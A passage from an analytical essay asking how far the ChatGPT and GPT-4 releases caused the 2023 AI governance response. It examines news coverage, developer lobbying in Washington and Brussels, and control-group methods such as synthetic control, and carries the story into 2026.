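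If applied to governments, the method would miss much of the effect people want to measure. Suppose ChatGPT led every government to go from 2 AI measures a year to 12. Because the increase is the same everywhere, $\delta_t$ would absorb all 10 extra measures and $\beta$ would be zero. The method can show that some governments reacted more than others, but not how much they all reacted.

It would also need a measure of how exposed each government was to the releases. The size of a country's AI industry is an obvious candidate, but about 89% of the generative AI investment that Stanford HAI counted in 2023 went to the United States. By that measure, the most exposed government would also have by far the most money at stake. With so few governments to compare, an analyst would have little chance of separating the effect of exposure to ChatGPT from the effect of the investment.

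## What part did news coverage play?

As with investment, the releases produced much of the news coverage, but some would have appeared without them. The amount of coverage also depends on what else is in the news and on how journalists react to one another. A government that responds to headlines may therefore react strongly to one breakthrough and hardly notice another of the same size.

### How coverage changed after the launch

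*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after it. The study covers 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, of which eight are American, five British and five Indian. It excludes sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times. Google searches of the 18 sites for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" returned 15,539 articles, but most were duplicates or didn't mention AI in their text, and the final sample had 5,846.

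The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase, which doesn't match these averages. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while that of the Indian sites grew about tenfold. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the launch, so AI was almost a new subject for its audience. This might help explain why support for regulation rose most among Republicans in the survey by Hatz and colleagues, though that is a guess.

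Ryazanov and colleagues also studied how the articles described AI. They used a program that labels each sentence with "semantic frames", the kinds of situation its words describe. For example, the verb "warn" signals a warning. In 49,120 sentences about AI, the share of frames that were warnings tripled after the launch, and leaders of companies and governments appeared more often. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may be because articles mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to include such a frame. But frames related to danger also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

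Two people read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other judged this of 31% and 67.5%. Threats with no particular harm named roughly doubled.

Other studies found a calmer tone. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rate 24,827 English-language articles from 2018 to November 2023, and classed 66% as neutral and 28% as positive. Articles on regulation and security were the least positive. About an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, so the sample leans towards good news. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands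 and Brazil that found more critical reporting than people had assumed.

The sixfold rise has several weaknesses as an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Google may favour recent articles, which would inflate the later count, and the sample leaves out the subscription newspapers that many officials read. The study also compares two periods without projecting the earlier trend forward, although most previous research had found AI coverage growing since the mid-2010s. Ryazanov and colleagues say that their method can't establish causation, but later write that some trends can "almost certainly" be attributed to the release. The second half of their sample covers the six months to 31 May 2023, so its average can't separate coverage of ChatGPT's release from coverage of later events such as GPT-4, the pause letter and the Senate hearing.

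### Who led the debate in Sweden?

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) asked who led the Swedish debate on AI. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 318 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics from different fields read these 74 and recorded whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk (such as biased software), a long-term risk (such as human extinction) or no risk.

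Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people in business 15, politicians 14, and campaign groups or other non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and business people co-wrote the other four. The number of articles rose from January 2023, and those about short-term risks increased faster than those about long-term risks. Only 11 articles concerned long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most of the politicians who wrote articles didn't argue about risk at all.

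Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, rather than politicians, led the debate. Their data don't fully support this, because they show only who published opinion pieces. Newspaper editors choose what to print, and a minister who wants a new rule has more direct ways to get one. The study also didn't test whether Swedish politicians later adopted the academics' arguments. Still, it suggests that news of a release can reach politicians through a few commentators whose interests have little to do with the new model's capabilities. Four articles by one mathematician made up about a third of what Swedish readers saw on long-term risk.

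### Two theories of public attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that a public problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent briefly and then fades, usually unsolved. This "issue-attention cycle" has five stages, which Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list as a period before the public notices the problem, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", a realisation of what progress would cost, a gradual decline in interest, and a final stage in which the problem still gets more attention than it did at first. Applied to ChatGPT, the theory predicts a steep rise in coverage, some months of alarm and excitement, and then a decline as people learn what regulation would cost. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Government activity peaked during or just after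 the peak in public concern. In five policy areas, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Because they grouped the changes by decade, "just after" could mean several years, so their results can't be used to predict how many months a government will take to respond to a launch.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, such as hurricanes and oil spills, that suddenly push a problem onto the political agenda. He defines them as rare, harmful events that affect a particular community and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the disasters and accidents it studied changed which issues dominated their policy field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate afterwards. This predicts that the months after an AI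 launch will bring a burst of attention and a contest between people with ready-made proposals and people who want to wait until the alarm passes. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) adds that such events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but don't create policy by themselves.

ChatGPT's launch does not fit Birkland's definition well. It caused no obvious harm on the day, had no particular location, and came to officials' notice over weeks. It more closely resembles what Kingdon called a symbol, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology. Kingdon argued that a symbol reinforces something already under way, and governments were drafting many AI rules before the launch. Birkland also admits that nobody can tell how strongly an event focuses attention until its effects appear, often over about two years. His theory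 can help explain 2023, but it is little help in predicting which future launch will matter.

### Several waves of coverage

The press took longer than the public to react to ChatGPT. The Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage took off only in January and February 2023. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December and 2,716 in February. According to The Decoder, the announcement of Microsoft's investment raised the average level of coverage, which then peaked on 7 and 8 February, when Microsoft launched the new Bing and Google had just presented Bard. This peak came about five weeks before the release of GPT-4, as Microsoft and Google competed over chatbots.

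News coverage then widened from chatbots to the dangers of AI. GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out in March. On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. The Senate hearing and the statement on extinction followed later that month.

Xian and colleagues found that articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May. They suggest the cause was a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. But Hinton's departure had become news on 1 May, and committees of the European Parliament voted on the AI Act on 11 May. A weekly count can't separate the effects of these three events. Two of them were government actions, so some of the coverage resulted from the political response rather than causing it.

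The delay between a release and a government's action depends on which event the count starts from:

| Government action | Days after ChatGPT | Days after the February peak in coverage | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 30 March | 120 | 50 | 16 |
| China's draft on generative AI, 11 April | 132 | 62 | 28 |
| White House meeting, 4 May | 155 | 85 | 51 |
| US Senate hearing, 16 May | 167 | 97 | 63 |
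| Voluntary commitments, 21 July | 233 | 163 | 129 |
| US executive order, 30 October | 334 | 264 | 230 |

Counting from ChatGPT's launch suggests that governments took four months or more to respond. Counting from GPT-4 suggests that the first of them took about two weeks. To see why the data can't settle the matter, let t be the number of weeks since ChatGPT's launch and $Y_t$ the amount of government action in that week beyond what would have happened anyway. Then

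$$Y_t = f(t) + g(t - 15),$$

where f is the delayed effect of ChatGPT, and g is the effect of GPT-4 and the later waves, which began about 15 weeks after the launch. Before week 15, g is zero and any extra action is due to ChatGPT. After that, researchers observe only the sum. A slow reaction to ChatGPT and a fast reaction to GPT-4 would produce the same series. More countries wouldn't help much, because almost all of them saw the two releases in the same order and 15 weeks apart.

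None of the actions in the table falls in the first 15 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Either ChatGPT alone was not enough to make these governments act, or they needed more time. A short delay between a release and a government action can also be misleading. The Italian order came 16 days after GPT-4's release, but the months of media coverage that led to it had begun before then.

### The same capability, a large or small reaction

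Journalists follow one another, so a story can grow after the original news is over. Suppose a release leads to 100 articles on the first day, and each day's articles prompt r times as many the next day. For r below 1, the total is

$$100 + 100r + 100r^2 + \dots = \frac{100}{1 - r}.$$

The same release leads to a total of 200 articles if r is 0.5, 500 if r is 0.8, and 1,000 if r is 0.9. A rival story that takes reporters away could lower r from 0.9 to 0.8 and halve the coverage.

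There is some evidence from Brazil that the amount of AI coverage only loosely follows advances in capability. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found an average of 14.7 articles a day about AI, and four days with exceptionally many. The busiest was 13 July 2023, when 19 of 53 articles concerned the Brazilian launch of Bard, a chatbot that Google had begun to release elsewhere in March. One of the other peaks came from a $277 billion rise in Nvidia's market value, and the other two came from new rules on AI in elections. Daily counts at the ten largest sources rose and fell together, perhaps because they copied one another or simply because they reacted to the same events. But Brazilian outlets also reprinted many BBC articles, so a story that does well at the BBC can add to the coverage in Brazil.

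In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht argues that which AI events reach policymakers depends partly on luck, because a minor issue can make headlines in a slow week and a major one can be missed on a busy day in the markets. His example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through problems step by step before answering. Leicht describes the response to its wider release as "a self-reinforcing media reaction to a fairly marginal technical event". DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but the sharpest market reaction came a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The model had not changed in that week, but investors and journalists had seen each other's reactions, and the fall in share prices then became news itself.

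Investors and officials may have reacted to R1 because it came from China, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek appeared to have spent much less than its American rivals. They could reasonably care about all three even if R1 was no more capable than existing models. If this explains the reaction, luck mattered less than Leicht suggests. But the reaction still didn't depend mainly on how far capabilities had advanced, so a forecaster who knew only R1's test results would not have predicted it. Leicht gives no figures for coverage or policy, so his example can't show how much of the reaction was a response to earlier reactions.

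### Is coverage only a mediator?

Coverage that the releases produced is only a mediator, so a defender of the strong claim can rightly say that it doesn't weaken the case for the releases as a cause. That argument doesn't apply to articles that would have appeared anyway, including those about the image generators of summer 2022, or to articles that merely reported what governments had done.

The objection also concerns only the past. Suppose a release leads to 2 government measures with no coverage, plus 1 more for every 1,000 articles. If 10,000 articles appeared, governments took 12 measures, and the release caused all of them. But a similar release that drew only 2,000 articles would lead to 4 measures, so someone who expected 12 again would be wrong by a factor of three. The events of 2023 provide only one such outcome, so they can't show whether the number of measures was typical or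 the result of unusually heavy coverage.

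## How far did developers shape the response to their own releases?

OpenAI chose when and how to release ChatGPT and GPT-4. It then advised and lobbied the governments that were deciding how to react, as did Google, Microsoft and others. AI developers in 2023 were thus in a similar position to a drug company that picks the day on which patients take its new drug, then sits on the panel that judges how well they have recovered. It would be hard to trust the result of such a trial, however suddenly the treatment reached the patients.

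Let D stand for the developers' decisions, R for the releases and Y for the governance response:

$$D \rightarrow R \rightarrow Y, \qquad D \rightarrow Y.$$

Developers influenced the response directly by lobbying officials, as well as through their releases. An analyst who looks only at the releases and the response will credit the releases with the effects of that lobbying. Some of the lobbying was a response to the releases, which makes it a mediator, like the money they attracted. But OpenAI was already lobbying in Brussels before it launched ChatGPT, and that earlier lobbying is a confounder.

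OpenAI also used ChatGPT itself in its lobbying. In *Byte by byte*, a study of lobbying over the EU AI Act by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Dutch member of the European Parliament Kim van Sparrentak recalls that OpenAI gave her a presentation on what ChatGPT could do. The group says OpenAI regularly did this in its meetings. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that releasing systems gradually had brought people into the debate "more effectively than if they hadn't had firsthand experience with these tools". He wrote this after the launch had succeeded, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI released ChatGPT to influence governments. It does show that by May 2023 the company counted public reaction among the benefits of a release.

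### Three claims about influence

Arguments about the industry's influence often blur three claims:

- Officials consulted developers.
- Developers changed the text of a measure.
- Developers changed whether a government acted at all.

An entry in an official's diary is enough to show consultation. To show that a company changed a text, a researcher needs a request from the company and a later draft that matches it. Ideally, the earlier draft differed on that point and nobody else was asking for the same change. To show that developers changed whether a government acted, the researcher also has to estimate what the government would have done if the developers had said nothing. The table applies these standards to six episodes.

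| Episode | Did officials consult developers? | Did developers change the text? | Did they change whether government acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Yes | No law followed | No sign of it |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Almost certainly | The commitments needed their consent; the executive order did not |
| Senate forums, from September 2023 | Yes | No comprehensive law followed | Unclear |
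| Safety policies for the Bletchley summit | Yes | Yes, they wrote the policies | No sign of it |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Yes, often | On some points | No |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Yes | On some points | No, but the talks stalled |

### Washington and Bletchley

In his written testimony for the 16 May hearing, Altman suggested that the US government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. Several senators liked the idea, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham supported a new federal agency for AI. But Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that there was no immediate sign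 of sweeping new rules, and Congress created neither an agency nor a licence. Altman may have influenced what the senators talked about, though some may already have favoured an agency.

The voluntary commitments are the clearest case of developers helping to write the response to their own releases. In his testimony, Altman mentioned a discussion with the president and vice president earlier in May and said that OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps". About nine weeks later, seven companies promised, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release. Altman had proposed such testing, but it is an obvious enough requirement that the White House could have thought of it alone. The form of the agreement is stronger evidence of the companies' influence. Because the commitments were voluntary, each company could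 refuse any wording it disliked, which it could not do with the executive order that followed.

That autumn, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a series of "AI Insight Forums" to educate politicians and their staff and, as TIME reported, to build momentum for a comprehensive law. The first took place behind closed doors on 13 September. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google attended, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. The forums did not lead to a comprehensive law.

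A year later, lawmakers and lobbyists told reporters that the industry's campaign had succeeded, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. That may not show that developers talked Congress out of legislating, because lobbyists have a reason to take credit for a stalled bill and most bills in Congress stall. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* notes that Congress had stalled in the same way on privacy and social media.

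For the Bletchley summit, the British government set out best practices and got the leading developers to describe their own safety policies. TIME reported that researchers found many of the policies fell short of those practices. None of the companies let safety testers check the data behind their models or supplied the results of such checks. The government wrote the questions, but the companies had a lot of control over what the summit learned because they decided which ones to answer. That doesn't show that Britain would have cancelled the summit without them.

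### What companies asked for in Brussels

The evidence on the AI Act is better, because Corporate Europe Observatory obtained companies' position papers through freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and finished its study before the final negotiations, so the documents it obtained are more useful than its conclusion that the companies had largely won.

Developers had plenty of access to EU policymakers. MEPs registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023, up to 12 October, and two thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56% in 2019–22. Senior officials at the European Commission held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry. OpenAI, which met MEPs seven times, was new among the top lobbyists. Microsoft also seems to have had inside information, because on 13 October it sent governments a paper on regulating only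 the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for them.

Some of the developers' influence came before the releases. Corporate Europe Observatory says that, after an intense push by large technology companies, the Council left the hard questions about general-purpose AI for the Commission to settle later. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI argued that the EU should regulate risky applications rather than the technology behind them. Microsoft was still making the same argument to the Commission in March 2023.

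By that month, the two MEPs in charge of Parliament's text had proposed to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. There were also 67 registered meetings on AI in March, more than in any other month, including four each for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Parliament then dropped the idea and gave foundation models a lighter set of duties. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. It may have, but the proposal also had opponents inside Parliament. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, said it would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. Companies also ask for meetings when a proposal threatens them, so the number of meetings partly reflects how strict the proposal was.

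Threats had less effect. Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. Parliament still adopted its duties for foundation models in June.

The position papers from that autumn allow a more direct check, because a reader can compare each request with the final law:

| Request | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Google: reject the special tier for advanced models | A tier for models with systemic risk |
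| Google and Microsoft: drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | A public summary of the training data and a copyright policy |
| Microsoft: cover only the most capable models | Duties for all general-purpose models, but lighter ones for open models |
| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | No general duty to use outside evaluators |
| Microsoft: focus on energy efficiency rather than environmental impact | Documentation of energy consumption |

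The companies clearly lost on the tier and on copyright, and Microsoft did not get its exemption for less capable models. Microsoft did get most of what it wanted on independent experts and energy, though others may also have influenced those outcomes. In August 2023, the US government sent European policymakers suggested edits, including one saying that experts need be only "sufficiently" independent.

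### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers had good access to at least one of these governments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to the start-up Mistral AI, wrote that the European Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. O also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the rules.

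The governments' position closely matched what these companies wanted. But a government can want a national AI industry without anyone lobbying for one, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said openly that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. The paper is therefore good evidence that developers and governments agreed, but weaker evidence that the developers persuaded the governments.

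It was also the closest developers came to stopping a major law in 2023. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three countries' resistance, and the whole Act might have failed without a deal before the European elections. Three weeks later, supporters of stricter regulation "won out", in TIME's words, and the Act kept binding duties for developers. Codes of practice remained as a way to comply with those duties, and the lighter treatment of open models suited Mistral, which published some of its models openly.

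### How many organisations lobbied?

Lobbyists in the United States must disclose what they lobby about, so researchers can count how many organisations raise AI. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, searches the disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, also included related subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. The approximate figures below are calculated from growth rates in the ABC News report and in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which republished an OpenSecrets analysis.

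| Year | Public Citizen | OpenSecrets |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 270 | – |
| 2020 | 297 | about 150 |
| 2021 | 262 | – |
| 2022 | 272 | about 160 |
| 2023 | 566 | 460 |
| 2024 | – | about 660 |
| 2025 | – | 774 |

The number of AI bills had been growing for years before ChatGPT, but the number of organisations lobbying on AI was flat from 2019 to 2022. That number then more than doubled by Public Citizen's count and nearly tripled by OpenSecrets', so almost the whole increase is above the earlier trend. Part of the increase may be relabelling. Truthout describes defence contractors adding "artificial intelligence" to filings about existing weapons programmes.

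Most of these organisations did not develop AI. Only 99 of the 566 that Public Citizen counted were technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists, followed by Intuit, which sells tax software. Corporations and their trade groups employed 85% of all the lobbyists, so the figures show that business in general had become interested in AI policy, but not which organisations got the policies they wanted.

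Government action also attracted lobbyists. The number who lobbied the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, as officials prepared and then issued the executive order. Cheng and Tanglis attribute the growth to both advances in AI and the order. In Brussels, where the AI Act was already under discussion, the technology sector's lobbying budgets rose by only 16% in two years, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

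### Capture or expertise?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules it wants at the public's expense. A company can do this by blocking rules, or by asking for rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. OpenAI's conduct in May 2023 could support either version of the charge, since Altman proposed licences in Washington and threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act within about a week. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for models above some capability threshold, while the European rules would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. But a company could hold both positions either because it sincerely feared future models or because it wanted to look responsible without much burden on its business.

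The developers' role can also be seen more favourably. In 2023 only they knew what data their models had learned from, how the models had done in testing, and what the next ones might do. Britain was only beginning to build an institute that could test such models for itself. Officials who refused to talk to developers would probably have written worse rules. Many of the people who warned about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, also had no company to protect. If governments acted because the warnings were sound, the developers informed the response without distorting it.

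Critics reply that the warnings themselves moved attention to where developers wanted it. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk got companies into meetings with senior politicians and distracted from harms that AI was already causing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). If so, developers influenced which subjects regulation addressed, and comparing drafts can't detect that.

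Developers have changed their positions too. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that regulation should not slow American AI down. By September 2026 he was backing a call to slow it down. Developers also disagree with one another. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Axios reports that attempts to override state laws have repeatedly failed, even with allies of the industry in the White House.

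### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Amodei published an outline for a US law on the most advanced models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would require:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
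- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies that make many small custom models can't. A draft that Anthropic published in June partly addresses this objection. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covered only developers that trained models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year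 on AI research. Most start-ups would fall well below those limits, but the rules could still burden a challenger that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic.

In September, Sacks had made a different objection, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and so can slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone can't make the others follow, and that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Anthropic has slowed down somewhat on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day waiting period, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports. That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for everyone. Competition could explain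 the difference, as Amodei's argument would predict, but so could a reluctance to wait longer.

Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will support it. By Bullock's account, the company has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing the law that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic endorses it. This is a better test of sincerity than anything in Altman's 2023 testimony, because endorsing a bill would commit the company to the burdens that bill imposes.

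OpenAI's June 2026 governance proposal raises a similar doubt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal was far more detailed on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure a model's risks.

Developers also have more money for politics than they did in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. AI companies, executives and investors gave much more, over $180 million, to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

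So far neither the money nor the warnings have produced a federal law. The developers asked for more than they had in 2023, but the government was less willing to act. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax" and the Speaker of the House said that Congress could not rush, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Later that month the laboratories signed another voluntary accord at the White House. In 2023, similar public warnings and voluntary promises led within months to an executive order with binding reporting rules, but VandeHei and Allen note that by early December 2026 there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

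### What a forecast has to assume

The governance response to a release depends on both the release and what developers do about policy. The events of 2023 provide one example of that response, to two public releases by a company that asked for regulation in general but resisted several specific rules. Using 2023 to predict the next response assumes that developers will act the same way again, but they could change their approach now that they have seen what happened last time.

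Developers will probably get meetings with senior officials within weeks of a major release, and will often have a draft ready before the government does. They are likely to have the most influence over voluntary agreements, which need their signature, and over technical details that few outsiders follow. They may not be able to stop a law as far advanced as the AI Act was in 2023, or to obtain one from a government that doesn't want it.

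It is much harder to predict whether developers will ask for rules at all. OpenAI's public position has changed at least twice since 2023, and it could change again if the company is preparing a share sale or losing ground to a rival. Forecasters should state what they expect developers to ask for, and give a separate estimate for the case where developers use their money and access to oppose regulation outright. Nobody has yet seen how governments respond to a breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT when its developers insist that no new rules are needed.

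## Can other countries or policy areas serve as a control group?

Interest rate changes, layoffs and a new Congress all overlapped with the releases. Projecting an earlier trend forward can't remove their influence, but a control group might. If some governments had gone through 2023 without ChatGPT and GPT-4, their behaviour would show roughly what the others would have done anyway. Analysts can look for such a group among countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, or among policy areas other than AI in the legislatures that reacted.

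### Weighting the comparison

The storm example used difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form gives every untreated unit equal weight. Synthetic control looks for the weighted average of untreated units that best matches the treated unit before the event, then tracks that average afterward. The numbers below are invented counts of parliamentary hearings on technology in three countries. Only country A gets a new chatbot.

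| Country | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Hearings in A rose by 10, from an average of 10 before the release to 20 after it. Hearings in B did not change and those in C rose by 8, from an average of 16, so the average rise in the untreated countries was 4. Difference-in-differences subtracts that 4 from A's 10 and gives an effect of 6 hearings. But before the release, hearings had been growing by 1 a year in A and by 2 a year in the average of B and C, so that average was a poor comparison for A. Synthetic control instead gives B a weight of three quarters and C a weight of one quarter, which produces 9, 10 and 11 hearings in the three years before the release, exactly as in A. The same weights produce 12 hearings in year 4, compared with A's 20, so the estimated effect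 is 8.

With more countries, a computer chooses the weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{t \le T_0} \Big( Y_{At} - \sum_i w_i Y_{it} \Big)^2, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $Y_{At}$ is the outcome in A in year t, $Y_{it}$ is the outcome in untreated country i, $w_i$ is that country's weight, and $T_0$ is the last year before the release.

### A model case: the word "delve"

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether ChatGPT had changed how people speak. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, especially "delve". The researchers transcribed podcasts, kept 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation, and compared each favoured word with a synthetic control, a mixture of other words whose use had followed a similar trend. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18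 months after the launch, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control.

Yakura and colleagues list three assumptions behind that number:

- No anticipation. Speakers could not have foreseen the release and changed their vocabulary early.
- A good fit before the release, over a long period. The study matched words on six years of monthly data.
- No interference. The release must not have changed the use of the comparison words.

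The researchers regard interference as the hardest problem, since ChatGPT could in principle shift all language, including the comparison words. Someone who says "delve" more may say "explore" less, so for each word ChatGPT favours, they excluded the 20 words closest in meaning from the comparison group. They also kept only comparison words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do.

They then ran the same analysis on each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how closely the two had matched before the launch. A given word would rank first out of 101 by chance about 1% of the time. With n comparison units, this test can never give a probability below 1/(n + 1), so the minimum with ten untreated countries is about 9%. Reaching 5% would take 19 countries, each with a long record of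 AI policy before the release to match on.

### Countries without access

*Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) did find enough countries for a comparison, though of programming activity. It compared 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT at launch with 27 where it did not, using quarterly GitHub data from 2020 to early 2023. Code uploads, projects and active developers per 100,000 people all rose in the countries with access relative to the others. Some of that gap may have had other causes. For example, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and many Russian programmers had left the country in 2022 because of the war.

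People in the countries without access also used ChatGPT. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, had the chatbot polish scientific abstracts written before its launch and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. They applied the program to new preprints, papers that scientists post before journal review. By August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries where OpenAI restricted it. Use was highest in China. Scientists there may have needed more help with English, but among Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was again higher in those with restrictions.

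If restrictions on ChatGPT didn't stop scientists from using it, they are very unlikely to have stopped officials from hearing about it. Suter and colleagues found that talk about AI surged in all four legislatures they studied, so none of the four could serve as an untreated comparison.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) has a more usable control group. A petition website gave its users an AI writing tool, but users in Australia, New Zealand and India got it later, so those countries served as controls in a comparison of 279,131 petitions. The tool changed the petitions' language but did not make them more successful. Hearing about the tool would not have changed the petitions people wrote in India, whereas hearing about ChatGPT was enough to start a parliamentary debate.

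Researchers can still compare countries that were all exposed, as long as they describe the result correctly. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, measured how far the abstracts of 13,847 articles differed from recent work. After 2022, articles from institutions in countries where English is not dominant lost more of their relative novelty than articles from English-speaking countries. Because authors everywhere could use ChatGPT, Safari and Babaei describe this as an unequal shift between two groups, not as the effect of adopting the tool. A finding that Europe regulated more than America after the releases could be described the same way.

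### China was not untreated

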